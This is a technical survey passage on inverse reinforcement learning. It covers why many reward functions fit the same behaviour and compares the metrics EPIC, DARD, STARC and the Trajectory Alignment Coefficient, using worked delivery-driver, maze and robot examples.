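Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same family of rewards in another way. For a task of fixed length, an observer can assign any value to each state at each step, and exactly one reward will fit both those values and the observed policy. For example, the observer can assign a high value to being in a traffic jam, as long as the reward for taking the road that leads there is low enough to compensate.

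This freedom exists because the policy contains fewer independent numbers than there are unknown rewards. The delivery driver has two choices in each of two states, so there are four unknown rewards, but the policy contains only two independent numbers, 66% and 73%. This leaves one number undetermined for each state, which corresponds to the potential's value in that state. Watching the driver for longer would make the two percentages more precise but wouldn't provide the missing numbers.

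### Swapping the destinations

A smaller example shows when the choice of reward starts to matter. An agent at S turns left to reach L or right to reach R, and the episode then ends. The noise scale and discount factor are both one. The true reward is $\ln 3$ (about 1.1) at L and zero elsewhere, so the agent goes left with probability $3/(3+1)$, or 75%. The table shows four rewards from the family that fits this behaviour. Its last column gives the probability of going left if left instead leads to R and right leads to L.

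| Reward | Turning left | Turning right | At L | At R | Goes left | Goes left after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes L (true) | 0 | 0 | ln 3 | 0 | 75% | 25% |
| Dislikes R | 0 | 0 | 0 | −ln 3 | 75% | 25% |
| Log-policy | ln ¾ | ln ¼ | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Enjoys turning left, dislikes L | ln 9 | 0 | −ln 3 | 0 | 75% | 96% |

Before the swap, no number of simulations could tell the four apart. After it, the original agent goes right three times out of four, to reach L. The agent with the log-policy reward still goes left three times out of four, because its reward comes from the turn itself. The last agent goes left almost every time, because it now gets the reward for turning left without ending up at L.

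The log-policy reward is wrong about this agent, but it could be right about one that likes turning left, wherever that leads. For that kind of agent, the log-policy reward would correctly predict the effect of the swap, and the reward in the first row would not. Behaviour in the original layout fits both kinds of agent equally well.

Shaping connects all four rows, so it looks like the culprit, and Rawat and Rust do show that rewards related by shaping can predict different behaviour under new transition dynamics. Yet according to Gleave and colleagues, two rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor have the same optimal policies under all dynamics. Both statements are true, because they concern slightly different formulas. Rawat and Rust average the potential over the places where an action used to lead, and attach the result to the action. Gleave and colleagues attach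 it to the transition that actually occurs:

$$\tilde r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \beta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the example, this version assigns $\ln \tfrac{3}{4}$ to any move from S to L and $\ln \tfrac{1}{4}$ to any move from S to R. After the swap, a right turn receives the higher reward, and the simulated agent correctly goes right 75% of the time. The log-policy reward fails because it assigns the higher value to a left turn that ends at R. Nobody had seen such a turn, so the data could not determine its reward.

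### Preferences that never affect a choice

Gleave and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve shaping. An agent can go to A, B or C, and prefers A to B and B to C. It is a perfect maximiser, so it always goes to A. An observer correctly infers that the agent likes A best, but wrongly infers that it prefers C to B. The simulated agent also always goes to A, so it matches the original exactly. If A becomes unreachable, the original agent goes to B, but the simulated one goes to C, which the original likes least.

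In principle, a noisy agent would reveal the mistake. A soft-optimal agent sometimes visits B and C, and the ratio of those visits shows which it prefers. But an agent that nearly always gets its first choice reveals very little about its other preferences, so this evidence may take a very long time to collect. If A, B and C are worth 10, 1 and 0 and the noise scale is one, the agent will average about one visit to B and half a visit to C in 10,000 choices.

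### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether these differences matter depends on what the observer plans to do with the reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which rewards an agent's policy leaves indistinguishable, and whether the differences between them would affect a given use. Besides scale and shaping, they identify a third kind of undetected difference, which they call S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible destinations of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. It can also change, by any amount, the reward of a transition that never happens, such as the left turn that ends at R.

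The table shows whether two rewards that fit the same soft-optimal behaviour will also predict the same behaviour elsewhere.

| How the rewards differ | Same environment | New dynamics | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, with the noise scaled to match | Same | Same | Same |
| Shaping attached to transitions | Same | Same | May differ |
| Redistribution between destinations | Same | May differ | Same |
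| Rewards in states the agent never visits | Same, from the usual starting states | May differ | Same, from the usual starting states |

Differences in scale are the least troublesome ambiguity. Doubling every reward doesn't change how a perfect maximiser behaves, and doubling both the rewards and the noise doesn't change how a soft-optimal agent behaves. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore set the noise scale to one and measure rewards in those units. This convention doesn't affect predictions, but it prevents comparisons of how strongly two people feel, because a driver who hates delays and chooses carelessly can behave exactly like one who mildly dislikes them and chooses carefully.

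Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. If the noise scale is known, a soft-optimal agent's policy determines its reward up to shaping and redistribution. Any reward that reproduces such an agent perfectly will therefore also rank every other policy correctly, as long as the environment does not change.

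Shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, because along any trajectory each step adds the potential of the next state and the following step subtracts it. Differences in return between policies therefore stay the same, even under the log-policy reward. In the original layout, that reward makes always going left better than always going right by $\ln \tfrac{3}{4} - \ln \tfrac{1}{4} = \ln 3$, which is exactly the true difference. Van der Laan and colleagues build their statistical method on this fact. A company could use it to compare two delivery routines on the same roads by the driver's own standards, without learning what those standards are.

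The guarantee is weaker for perfect maximisers. An observer who knows every optimal action in every state can find the best policies but, except in a few special cases, cannot rank the rest. In the A, B, C example, the observer knows that going to A is best but can still rank B and C in the wrong order. If the agent has several equally good actions but always takes the same one, the observer may not even be able to find all the best policies.

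All these results assume that the observer knows the agent's policy in every state. Real logs have gaps, and Rawat and Rust describe a finding that methods that match the logged states and actions leave values undetermined everywhere else. For example, a driver who has never left the city provides no direct evidence about country roads. Any reward inferred for those roads comes from the features and other assumptions the observer built into the model.

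### What a small change can do

Skalse and Abate find that the standard decision models offer no guarantee once the environment changes. Even if the dynamics change only slightly, and in only one state, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour will have different optimal policies in the new environment. On their measure of the distance between rewards, which runs from zero to one, the rewards that fit any given policy can be the maximum distance apart.

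In the delivery driver example, we could add 100 to the reward for a motorway trip that reaches the depot directly and subtract 400 from the reward for one that runs into a jam. With jams on 20% of trips, the changes cancel, since 0.8 × 100 = 0.2 × 400, and the simulated driver behaves exactly as before. If jams rise to 21%, the changes make the motorway five units worse on average. The real driver would hardly react and would still take the motorway on 66% of mornings, while the simulated driver would take it on about 1%.

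No sensible observer would choose that reward. The theorem describes the worst reward that fits, and a method that prefers small or simple rewards may do much better in practice. But checking how well the simulation matches the agent cannot rule out the absurd reward, because it also produces a perfect match. Observing the agent under several different dynamics would rule out many such rewards.

Changing the discount factor reveals shaping even when the potential is attached to transitions, because the shaping terms cancel only at the discount factor for which the observer calculated them. In the left-right example, when the discount factor drops from one to one half, the original agent values the later reward at L half as much and goes left 63% of the time. The log-policy reward arrives at the moment of the turn, so the simulated agent still goes left 75% of the time. The same problem would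 arise if an observer inferred a reward from impatient people and used it to plan patiently on their behalf.

Some predictions about new conditions are safe, however. Suppose a new toll on the motorway reduces the driver's reward by one unit. Subtracting one unit from every reward in the family keeps them all related by shaping, so they all predict that the driver will use the motorway on 42% of mornings. Even the log-policy reward gives the correct prediction. Rawat and Rust point to research that identifies classes of predictions that hold for every reward that fits. An economist forecasting the effect of a tax may therefore not need a unique reward, provided that the tax changes what people pay but not the transition dynamics.

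### Fixing the reward of one action

For other purposes, the observer needs an assumption that singles out one reward. Economists usually assume they know the reward of one action in each state, often called the anchor action. In Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor action is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model. Magnac and Thesmar proved that knowing the anchor action's reward in every state is enough to recover the other rewards from the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor.

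Suppose an observer of the delivery driver knows that the back road and leaving a jam are both worth −2. In a jam, the driver's 73:27 split between leaving and waiting means that waiting is worth one unit less than leaving, or −3. The value of being in the jam is the value of leaving minus the logarithm of its probability, −2 − ln 0.73 = −1.69. At the junction, the 66:34 split between the motorway and the back road means that the motorway is worth 0.66 more, or −1.34. The risk of a jam accounts for 0.20 × (−1.69) = −0.34 of that. The remaining −1 is the reward for taking the motorway, so the observer has recovered all the driver's rewards.

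Here both anchor actions lead straight to the depot, which keeps the arithmetic simple. In general, the observer has to solve an equation that links the values of different states through the anchor action $a_s$:

$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a_s)\,V(s') - \sigma \log \pi(a_s \mid s)$$

Everything in it except $V$ is known, and it has a single solution.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, but Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right about fitting, because an observer can pick any anchor and still reproduce the behaviour perfectly. For the same reason, the observer can never tell from behaviour in that environment that the anchor is wrong.

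If the observer mistakenly believes that leaving a jam is worth −1, the same steps give −2 for waiting and −1.2 for the motorway. These rewards reproduce both of the driver's percentages. But if jams come to affect half of all motorway trips, the observer will predict that the driver takes the motorway on 61% of mornings, when the correct figure is 54%. In the left-right example, an observer might assume that turning right and arriving at either destination are each worth zero. The observer would then attribute the whole preference to a liking for turning left, and would make the wrong prediction when the destinations are swapped.

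A good anchor needs support from outside the behavioural data. Rawat and Rust discuss a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in paid instalments. Readers can stop at any time, and Lee and colleagues assume that stopping brings no further reward or penalty. This is plausible for someone who simply closes the app, but less plausible for a reader who will be annoyed at missing the ending. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a looser anchor, where the observer fixes the average reward of a reference policy in each state instead of the reward of a single action.

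### Assuming that only states matter

Machine-learning researchers have more often assumed that the reward depends only on the state. In the left-right example, this assumption rules out the log-policy reward and any liking for turning left. The remaining rewards all make L worth $\ln 3$ more than R, and they all predict the effect of the swap correctly. But we still can't tell whether the agent likes L or dislikes R. Shehab and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent moves from A to B and may be attracted to B or trying to get away from A.

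Adversarial IRL, introduced by Fu and colleagues, relies on this restriction. It trains a classifier to distinguish the original agent's transitions from those of a simulated agent, while training the simulated agent to make its transitions harder to distinguish. The classifier's score for a transition has the form $g(s) + \beta h(s') - h(s)$, where $g$ is meant to recover the true reward and $h$ to absorb the shaping. Kang shows that, with deterministic outcomes and perfect training, the whole score equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. This is again the log-policy reward, so the score as a whole gives no more information than behavioural cloning would. Any further information about the reward must come from how the score splits into $g$ and $h$.

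According to Kang, the split recovers the true reward, up to a constant, under four conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The possible transitions connect the states closely enough. If they fall into separate groups, each group can have its own constant.
- Training reaches an exact equilibrium, in which the classifier can no longer tell the two agents apart.

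If rewards also depend on actions, infinitely many splits fit equally well. If outcomes are random, the actions must also lead to sufficiently varied mixtures of next states, or some shaping will remain undetected. Rawat and Rust observe that economic applications rarely meet these conditions, because what people gain or pay usually depends on what they do. Wrongly assuming that rewards depend only on the state can also make predictions worse. For an agent that enjoys turning left, a state-only reward predicts that it will go left 25% of the time after the swap, but it will actually do so 75% of the time.

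Many applied studies make neither assumption and write the reward as a weighted sum of a few features. If there are fewer weights than independent choice probabilities, the model may fail to fit, so behaviour can sometimes be evidence against it. A good fit still does not prove that the agent cares about those features rather than others that happened to vary with them.

Shehab and colleagues let the reward vary over time and choose the simplest one that fits. One of their methods finds the reward that changes least often. It works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as a single constant reward can explain the policy. Another looks for rewards that combine as few features as possible. In several small grid worlds, the recovered rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. Simplicity is a reasonable guide when an observer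 has nothing else to go on, but it does not always single out one reward, because liking L and disliking R are equally simple.

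## The case for comparing reward functions directly

If several rewards can produce the same behaviour, running a policy is an indirect way to learn which of them a method has inferred. In a benchmark, the researcher knows the original agent's true reward and can compare the inferred reward function with it directly, without running a policy. Gleave and colleagues believe they were the first to do this with a numerical measure, which they recommend reporting alongside rollout results.

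### Two ways a rollout can mislead

Gleave and colleagues argue that the rollout method makes two kinds of error. One is a false negative, which occurs when the inferred reward is right but the learning algorithm fails to find a good policy for it. Suppose an observer has worked out what the delivery driver values, but the simulated driver has had too little training and keeps circling the same block. The rollouts look nothing like the real driver's trips, so the observer discards a correct reward.

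A false positive occurs when the inferred reward is wrong but still produces the right behaviour in the test environment. For example, if the observer swaps the second and third choices of the agent that always goes to A, the simulated agent will still go to A. More training may fix a false negative but not a false positive.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers who keep adjusting a reward function until the rollouts look right can end up with one that works only for a particular algorithm and environment.

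Subtracting one reward from the other is no better. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying every reward by a thousand creates a large numerical difference without changing any preference. Conversely, a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank all policies in opposite orders. A useful distance has to ignore changes of scale and register differences in how the rewards rank policies.

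### How EPIC works

Gleave and colleagues call their measure the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. Its first step removes potential shaping, which changes a reward without changing the best policy. The researcher draws two states, $S$ and $S'$, and an action $A$ independently from chosen distributions, and converts each reward to a canonical form:

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\beta\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \beta\, r(S,A,S')\big]$$

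Shaping the reward with a potential $\Phi$ adds $\beta\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first term. It also adds $-\Phi(s)$ to the average reward for leaving $s$ and $-\Phi(s')$ to the average for leaving $s'$. Subtracting the average for $s$ and adding $\beta$ times the average for $s'$ removes both potentials. Only constants remain, and the last term cancels them.

The second step removes scale. The researcher evaluates both canonical rewards on transitions drawn from a coverage distribution $\mathcal{D}$, finds their Pearson correlation $\rho$, and converts it to a distance:

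$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(r_1, r_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is zero for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and one for exact opposites.

In the A, B, C example, the reward depends only on where the agent arrives, so its canonical form is the reward minus its average. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the inferred values are 2, 0 and 1, and $\mathcal{D}$ covers all three equally. The correlation is 0.5, and so is the EPIC distance, even though the rollouts would be identical. If the true values are 10, 1 and 0 and the inferred values are 10, 0 and 1, the distance falls to 0.09. The observer has still put B and C in the wrong order, but the difference between them is now small compared with how much the agent prefers A to either.

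### A path beside a cliff

Gleave and colleagues illustrate EPIC distance with four rewards for a grid of nine cells. Two of them, Sparse and Dense, assign quite different numbers to the same moves, but the distance between them is zero because Dense is a shaped and rescaled version of Sparse. Someone comparing the numbers by eye might wrongly reject Dense as a bad estimate of Sparse.

The other pair, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. Under both, the agent walks along the middle row, so rollouts could wrongly suggest that the rewards are equivalent. If the floor is slippery enough, the best policy for Cliff changes to walking along the top row, where the agent takes a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling into the cliff, which has a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.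 EPIC therefore detects the difference even if no one thinks to test a slippery floor.

A small distance also limits the damage from using the wrong reward. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be optimal policies for rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy measured by $r_1$. Gleave and colleagues prove that, in finite environments,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\|r_1\|_2}{1-\beta}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(r_1,r_2)$$

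The left side is the regret, and $\|r_1\|_2$ measures the overall size of the reward. $K$ describes how well the coverage distribution $\mathcal{D}$ represents the two policies' transitions. The bound requires that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in $\mathcal{D}$. If a policy makes a transition that never occurs in $\mathcal{D}$, no finite $K$ exists and the guarantee does not apply.

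The bound applies under any transition dynamics that meet this condition, including untested ones. Rollouts in one environment provide no such guarantee. But the bound can be very loose. With nine cells, five actions and uniform coverage of every conceivable transition, $K$ can be as large as 405. At a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier on the reward's size is then 648,000. The theorem establishes that regret approaches zero as the distance does, but it gives little information about how much an agent would lose at a distance of 0.27.

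### Asking about impossible transitions

EPIC covers all possible dynamics by pairing each state with other states drawn at random, whether or not the agent could travel between them. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that this makes it unreliable for rewards learned from data. For example, data on a household robot's movements contain no examples of the robot teleporting across a room, so a reward learned from them assigns that event an arbitrary value, which EPIC then includes in its averages.

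Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws the next states from a model of the environment instead:

$$C_T(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\beta\, r(s',A,S'') - r(s,A,S') - \beta\, r(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a state the agent could reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. The last term may still pair two states with no direct route between them, but those states will usually be close together. The final step computes the same Pearson distance as before.

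To isolate the problem, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that equals a shaped version of the true one on every feasible transition and returns random noise on every impossible one. In a simulated robot arm, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.53 under random exploration, and its DARD distance was zero. EPIC also misranked two rewards learned from data. It placed one learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182), although policies trained on the first did much worse. DARD ranked them correctly, with a distance of 0.064 for the reward learned from comparisons and 0.050 for the one learned by regression.

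Noise in the rewards for impossible transitions is irrelevant unless the environment might change, in which case the noise could become the agent's incentive. Wulfe and colleagues accept that two rewards could justifiably be called different for this reason. They also found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, as with a robot that moves a few millimetres per step, because errors in the learned reward are then much larger than the real differences.

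### Bounds in both directions

Skalse and colleagues object on more theoretical grounds that EPIC bounds regret relative to the size of the reward, which shaping can make as large as we like without changing the differences in return between policies. They argue that regret should instead be measured relative to the gap between the best and worst achievable returns, and they prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret measured this way. It gives no lower bound either, since some pairs of rewards with a positive EPIC distance between them rank all policies identically in every environment.

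They criticise DARD with a small example. An agent moves round three states in a fixed cycle, whatever actions it takes. Two rewards are zero on every transition in the cycle and differ only on transitions that can't happen. No policy is better than any other under either reward, yet the DARD distance between the two rewards is positive, because DARD's last term still depends on the rewards for some impossible transitions.

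Their own measures, called STAndardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics, have three steps. The first converts each reward to a canonical form that removes both shaping and redistribution, the shifting of reward between an action's possible destinations without changing its average. The second divides the result by its size, and the third measures the distance between the two results. One way to carry out the first step is to choose any fixed policy $\pi$, find the value $V^\pi$ of each state under it, and compute

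$$c(r)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[r(s,a,S') + \beta V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\big]$$

This is how much better or worse an action is than what $\pi$ would do on average.

If $\pi$ chooses at random in the delivery driver example, then under the true reward the motorway is 0.25 better than the average at the junction and the back road is 0.25 worse. In a jam, leaving is 0.5 better than average and waiting is 0.5 worse. The log-policy reward, which encodes only the driver's choice probabilities, gives the same four numbers, so its STARC distance from the true reward is zero.

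Skalse and colleagues intend this result. They prove that two rewards have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order in the given environment, and these two rewards do. If jams come to affect half of all motorway trips, the researcher has to recompute the distance with the new dynamics. The motorway is now about 0.13 worse than average under the true reward and 0.13 better under the log-policy reward. If the last two steps use ordinary Euclidean length, the distance rises to 0.49 on a scale from zero to two. EPIC gives these two rewards a positive distance even under the original dynamics, because it measures differences that could matter under any dynamics.

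In exchange for this dependence on the environment, STARC metrics come with two guarantees. Skalse and colleagues call a distance $d$ sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $r_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\, d(r_1,r_2)$$

So if the distance is small, following $r_2$ can lose only a small share of the gap between the best and worst returns under $r_1$. This applies to any two policies, not just optimal ones, which matters because real training rarely reaches the optimum. A distance is complete if some pair of policies also has a regret of at least a constant $L$ times the distance times that gap, so a large distance means that a serious mistake is possible. STARC metrics are both sound and complete, and any other distance with both properties must agree with them to within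 constant factors.

Gleave and colleagues had shown that no distance can put a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. If every action sends the agent to a random state, every policy earns the same return and regret is always zero. The two results are compatible because a STARC metric takes the dynamics into account, so it gives every pair of rewards in that environment a distance of zero.

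| Distance | Differences it ignores | Uses the dynamics | Proven bounds on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, scale | No | Upper, relative to the reward's size |
| DARD | Shaping, scale | Yes | None |
| STARC | Shaping, redistribution, scale | Yes | Upper and lower, relative to the range of returns |

In practice the advantage is moderate. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the equivalent STARC metric. The choice of how to measure size and distance could matter far more, since one variant of EPIC had a correlation of only 0.05. In larger environments, the researcher has to estimate the distance from samples, and sampling noise inflates it. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, when the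 correct answer is zero. A single estimate therefore means little, but the estimates still put five hand-written rewards in a sensible order, so they may be useful for ranking candidates.

### Ranking trajectories

All three distances need a true reward for comparison. Muslimani and colleagues replace it with a person's rankings. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient takes pairs of trajectories that the person has ranked, ranks the same pairs by their return under the reward being tested, and measures the agreement:

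$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ pairs tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Their example is a self-driving car whose reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky policy that completes the trip 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The three outcomes and the risky policy make six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches people's on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A rollout test would miss this mistake, because a policy trained on the reward would learn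 to drive safely if it could.

Shaping doesn't affect the coefficient as long as both trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. Otherwise, the potential of the starting state can reverse a ranking. Gleave and colleagues ran into the same problem when they correlated the returns of whole episodes. With random starting positions, that method gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56.

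Several 2026 papers have adopted the coefficient. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use it to evaluate rewards for pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic. They do this instead of training policies because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation and finding a truly optimal policy is infeasible. They also argue that ranking 500 trajectories tests the whole reward, while a trained policy shows only which behaviour the reward ranks highest. In the insulin task, a reward that a language model wrote from a realistic description of the goals scored 0.27. Having the model compare imagined outcomes and fitting a reward to its answers raised the score to 0.85.

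Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether seeing the coefficient helps people choose a reward. Eleven practitioners tuned eight weights for a simulated moon lander to match an expert's preferences. Policies trained on the resulting rewards reached the landing pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and 20% of the time otherwise. With only five or six people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers also trained rewards to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. Such a reward will score well on the pairs it was trained on, so testing it requires new pairs.

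Agreement on rankings doesn't guarantee a useful reward. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) reports that rewards with more accurate rankings of unseen demonstrations did not necessarily train better policies. One likely reason is that a ranking covers only the trajectories in the test, and a policy can produce others during training.

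### The mirage

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward to exploit this weakness. In a simulated maze, an agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. Their Mirage reward is identical to the true one except near a single spot across the wall from the start, where it gives more reward than the goal does. They measured its EPIC distance from the true reward using three sources of transitions.

| Source of transitions | EPIC distance × 1,000 |
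|---|---|
| Random exploration | 17 |
| Expert rollouts | 0.05 |
| Mixture of the two | 397 |

Random exploration rarely reaches the mirage, and an expert has no reason to go near it. Measured on data from either one alone, Mirage looks better than all four rewards that Gleave and colleagues learned from data. A mixture of the two reveals the flaw in Mirage because the expert part takes the agent around the wall and the random part makes it wander once it is there.

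They recommend choosing transitions that broadly cover what could plausibly happen, and they note that rollouts also reveal nothing about places the agent never visits. But rollouts would have caught this error, since policies trained on Mirage did badly in the maze. Training searches for high rewards, so it tends to find a spot where the reward is too high even if the researcher never thought to look there. In the cliff example, the distance reveals an error that rollouts on a dry floor would miss, which is a good reason to use both methods.

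Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' 500 trajectories may have a similar gap. They come from policies at various stages of training on the true reward, so they include plenty of clumsy behaviour but perhaps little of the behaviour a wrong reward would encourage.

Narrow coverage may also explain a disappointing result in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of methods in which language models write and revise rewards for simulated robots. In the robot-arm tasks, the model-written rewards had EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But among the model-written rewards, the distance barely predicted which would train a successful policy, with a rank correlation of −0.08 in one set of tasks and +0.08 in another. The transitions came only from competent policies, the same kind of sample in which the mirage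 went undetected. The scores also depended on how quickly a policy could learn from each reward, which EPIC is designed to ignore.

### Finding something to compare with

The same benchmark raises doubts about the reference rewards. For two tasks, in which a humanoid robot must walk or crawl, the researchers wrote policies that scored highly by hopping backwards or rocking in place. An inferred reward at distance zero from such a reference would have the same faults.

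Real agents have no reference reward function to compare against, not even a faulty one. Success on benchmarks is some reason to trust an inference method, but it can't show that the method has correctly inferred the preferences of a particular taxi driver or mouse. Unlike the mouse, the driver could rank some trips, but the coefficient would then be only as accurate as those rankings.

Gleave and colleagues suggest another use for their distance when the true reward is unknown. Researchers could infer rewards by several methods or from several data sets and see which results cluster together. They argue that a large cluster is more likely to be correct, but this is persuasive only if the methods tend to make different mistakes. For example, several very flexible methods trained on the same trips could all produce rewards close to the log-policy reward, forming a tight cluster.

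## Separating errors in the reward from errors in training the simulated agent

Real agents come without a reference reward, so researchers usually go back to training a policy on the inferred reward and watching what it does. They then have to work out how much of the policy's behavior comes from the reward and how much from the training.

### Good policies, bad rewards

Gleave and colleagues ran into this problem in PointMaze, the simulated maze where they also tried their Mirage reward. They gave 100,000 steps of expert behaviour to adversarial IRL, which trains a policy and a reward against each other. In one version the reward could depend only on the state, and in another it could also depend on the action. They then froze each reward and trained nine new policies on it, each from a random start for a million steps. For comparison, they did the same with the true reward and with two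 rewards learned from other kinds of data. The table gives average returns under the true reward, with numbers closer to zero being better.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | Fresh policies |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | – | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.57 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | −5.43 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 |

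Both adversarial rewards succeeded when evaluated using the policies trained alongside them, but when evaluated using fresh policies they were about as bad as Mirage, which scored −30.4.

The training algorithm is probably not the problem, since it found good policies for the other three rewards in the same number of steps. Both adversarial rewards were at least 0.4 from the true reward in EPIC distance. EPIC ignores shaping, so these rewards were wrong, rather than correct rewards with a shaping term that made them unusually slow to learn from.

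It is harder to say how often adversarial IRL goes wrong in this way, because Gleave and colleagues ran each version five times and kept only the run with the highest true return. All nine fresh policies were therefore trained on the same reward, and the four discarded rewards might have done better or worse.

### Where the first policy never goes

In their HalfCheetah experiment, McKinney and colleagues repeated both the reward learning and the retraining. They varied the co-trained policy's training budget from one million to eight million steps. For each budget, they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh policies on each reward. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, so the amount of data did not depend on the budget, and the fresh policies used the same algorithm and settings as the co-trained ones. The fresh policies did better on rewards from small budgets than on those from large ones,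 so a general inability of the algorithm to learn can't explain the failures.

The difference was in the data. In one of the eight-million-step runs, nearly all the clips showed fast running, while the clips from a one-million-step run were spread more evenly from bad to good.

The same thing could happen to the delivery driver. Suppose a simulated driver, trained alongside the reward, begins by circling the block and soon learns not to. New data then contain no circling, so little in the fitting process keeps the reward for circling low. The co-trained driver never tries circling again, so it doesn't encounter any increase in that reward. But a driver trained from scratch starts by circling, and may find that it now earns a fairly high reward.

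Large errors can also arise by chance. For example, if the data barely cover 200 places, and the reward's errors there are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one, the largest error will be about 2.7 on average. A typical error is harmless, but if the largest makes a place look better than the real goal, a capable algorithm will tend to find that place.

McKinney and colleagues showed this in a 20 × 20 grid called "stay inside". A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The co-trained policies spent most of their time there, which left the learned rewards for the outer room largely unconstrained. To test each finished reward, they computed its soft-optimal policy directly instead of training one, so any failure had to come from the reward. Some of these policies did much better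 than their co-trained counterparts, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero, because the learned reward had spurious peaks in the outer room.

Averaging five reward models removed the failures. Every fresh policy did at least as well as its co-trained counterpart, and the co-trained policies hardly changed. If the models' errors are independent, averaging five cuts the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.45, of its original value, and the largest of 200 errors falls from about 2.7 to 1.2. Where there is plenty of data, the models already agree, so averaging changes little. Averaging can't remove errors that all five models share, and models fitted to resampled versions of the same comparisons may well share some.

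Training the first policy for longer doesn't always make the learned reward worse for training new policies. In a smaller grid with a single room, McKinney and colleagues found that the learned rewards moved away from the true one after about 400,000 steps, as measured by EPIC distance, but fresh policies did no worse. They suggest that there is little room for gradual decline in such a small grid, because the co-trained policy either finds the best behaviour every time or explores too little for reward learning to work at all.

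### Rewards that are slow to learn from

Older IRL algorithms, such as the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, had some protection against these failures because they solve for a new policy after every change to the reward. Modern adversarial methods skip that full solve to save computation, so they lack this protection.

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measured the consequences with simulated walking robots. A modern method inferred a reward from 100 expert trajectories, and an agent was then retrained on the finished reward in the same environment. The four-legged Ant ended with a negative true return. Hopper, Walker and Humanoid stopped improving well before they matched the expert.

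Sapora and colleagues made three changes to the reward learning. They kept every trajectory the policies had produced, so that the reward would continue to penalise old mistakes. They averaged five rewards, each trained with its own policy. They also occasionally reset a policy to a random initialisation, less often as training went on, which put unskilled behaviour back into the data. With these changes, new policies trained from scratch did much better, but in Walker and Ant they took a long time to improve.

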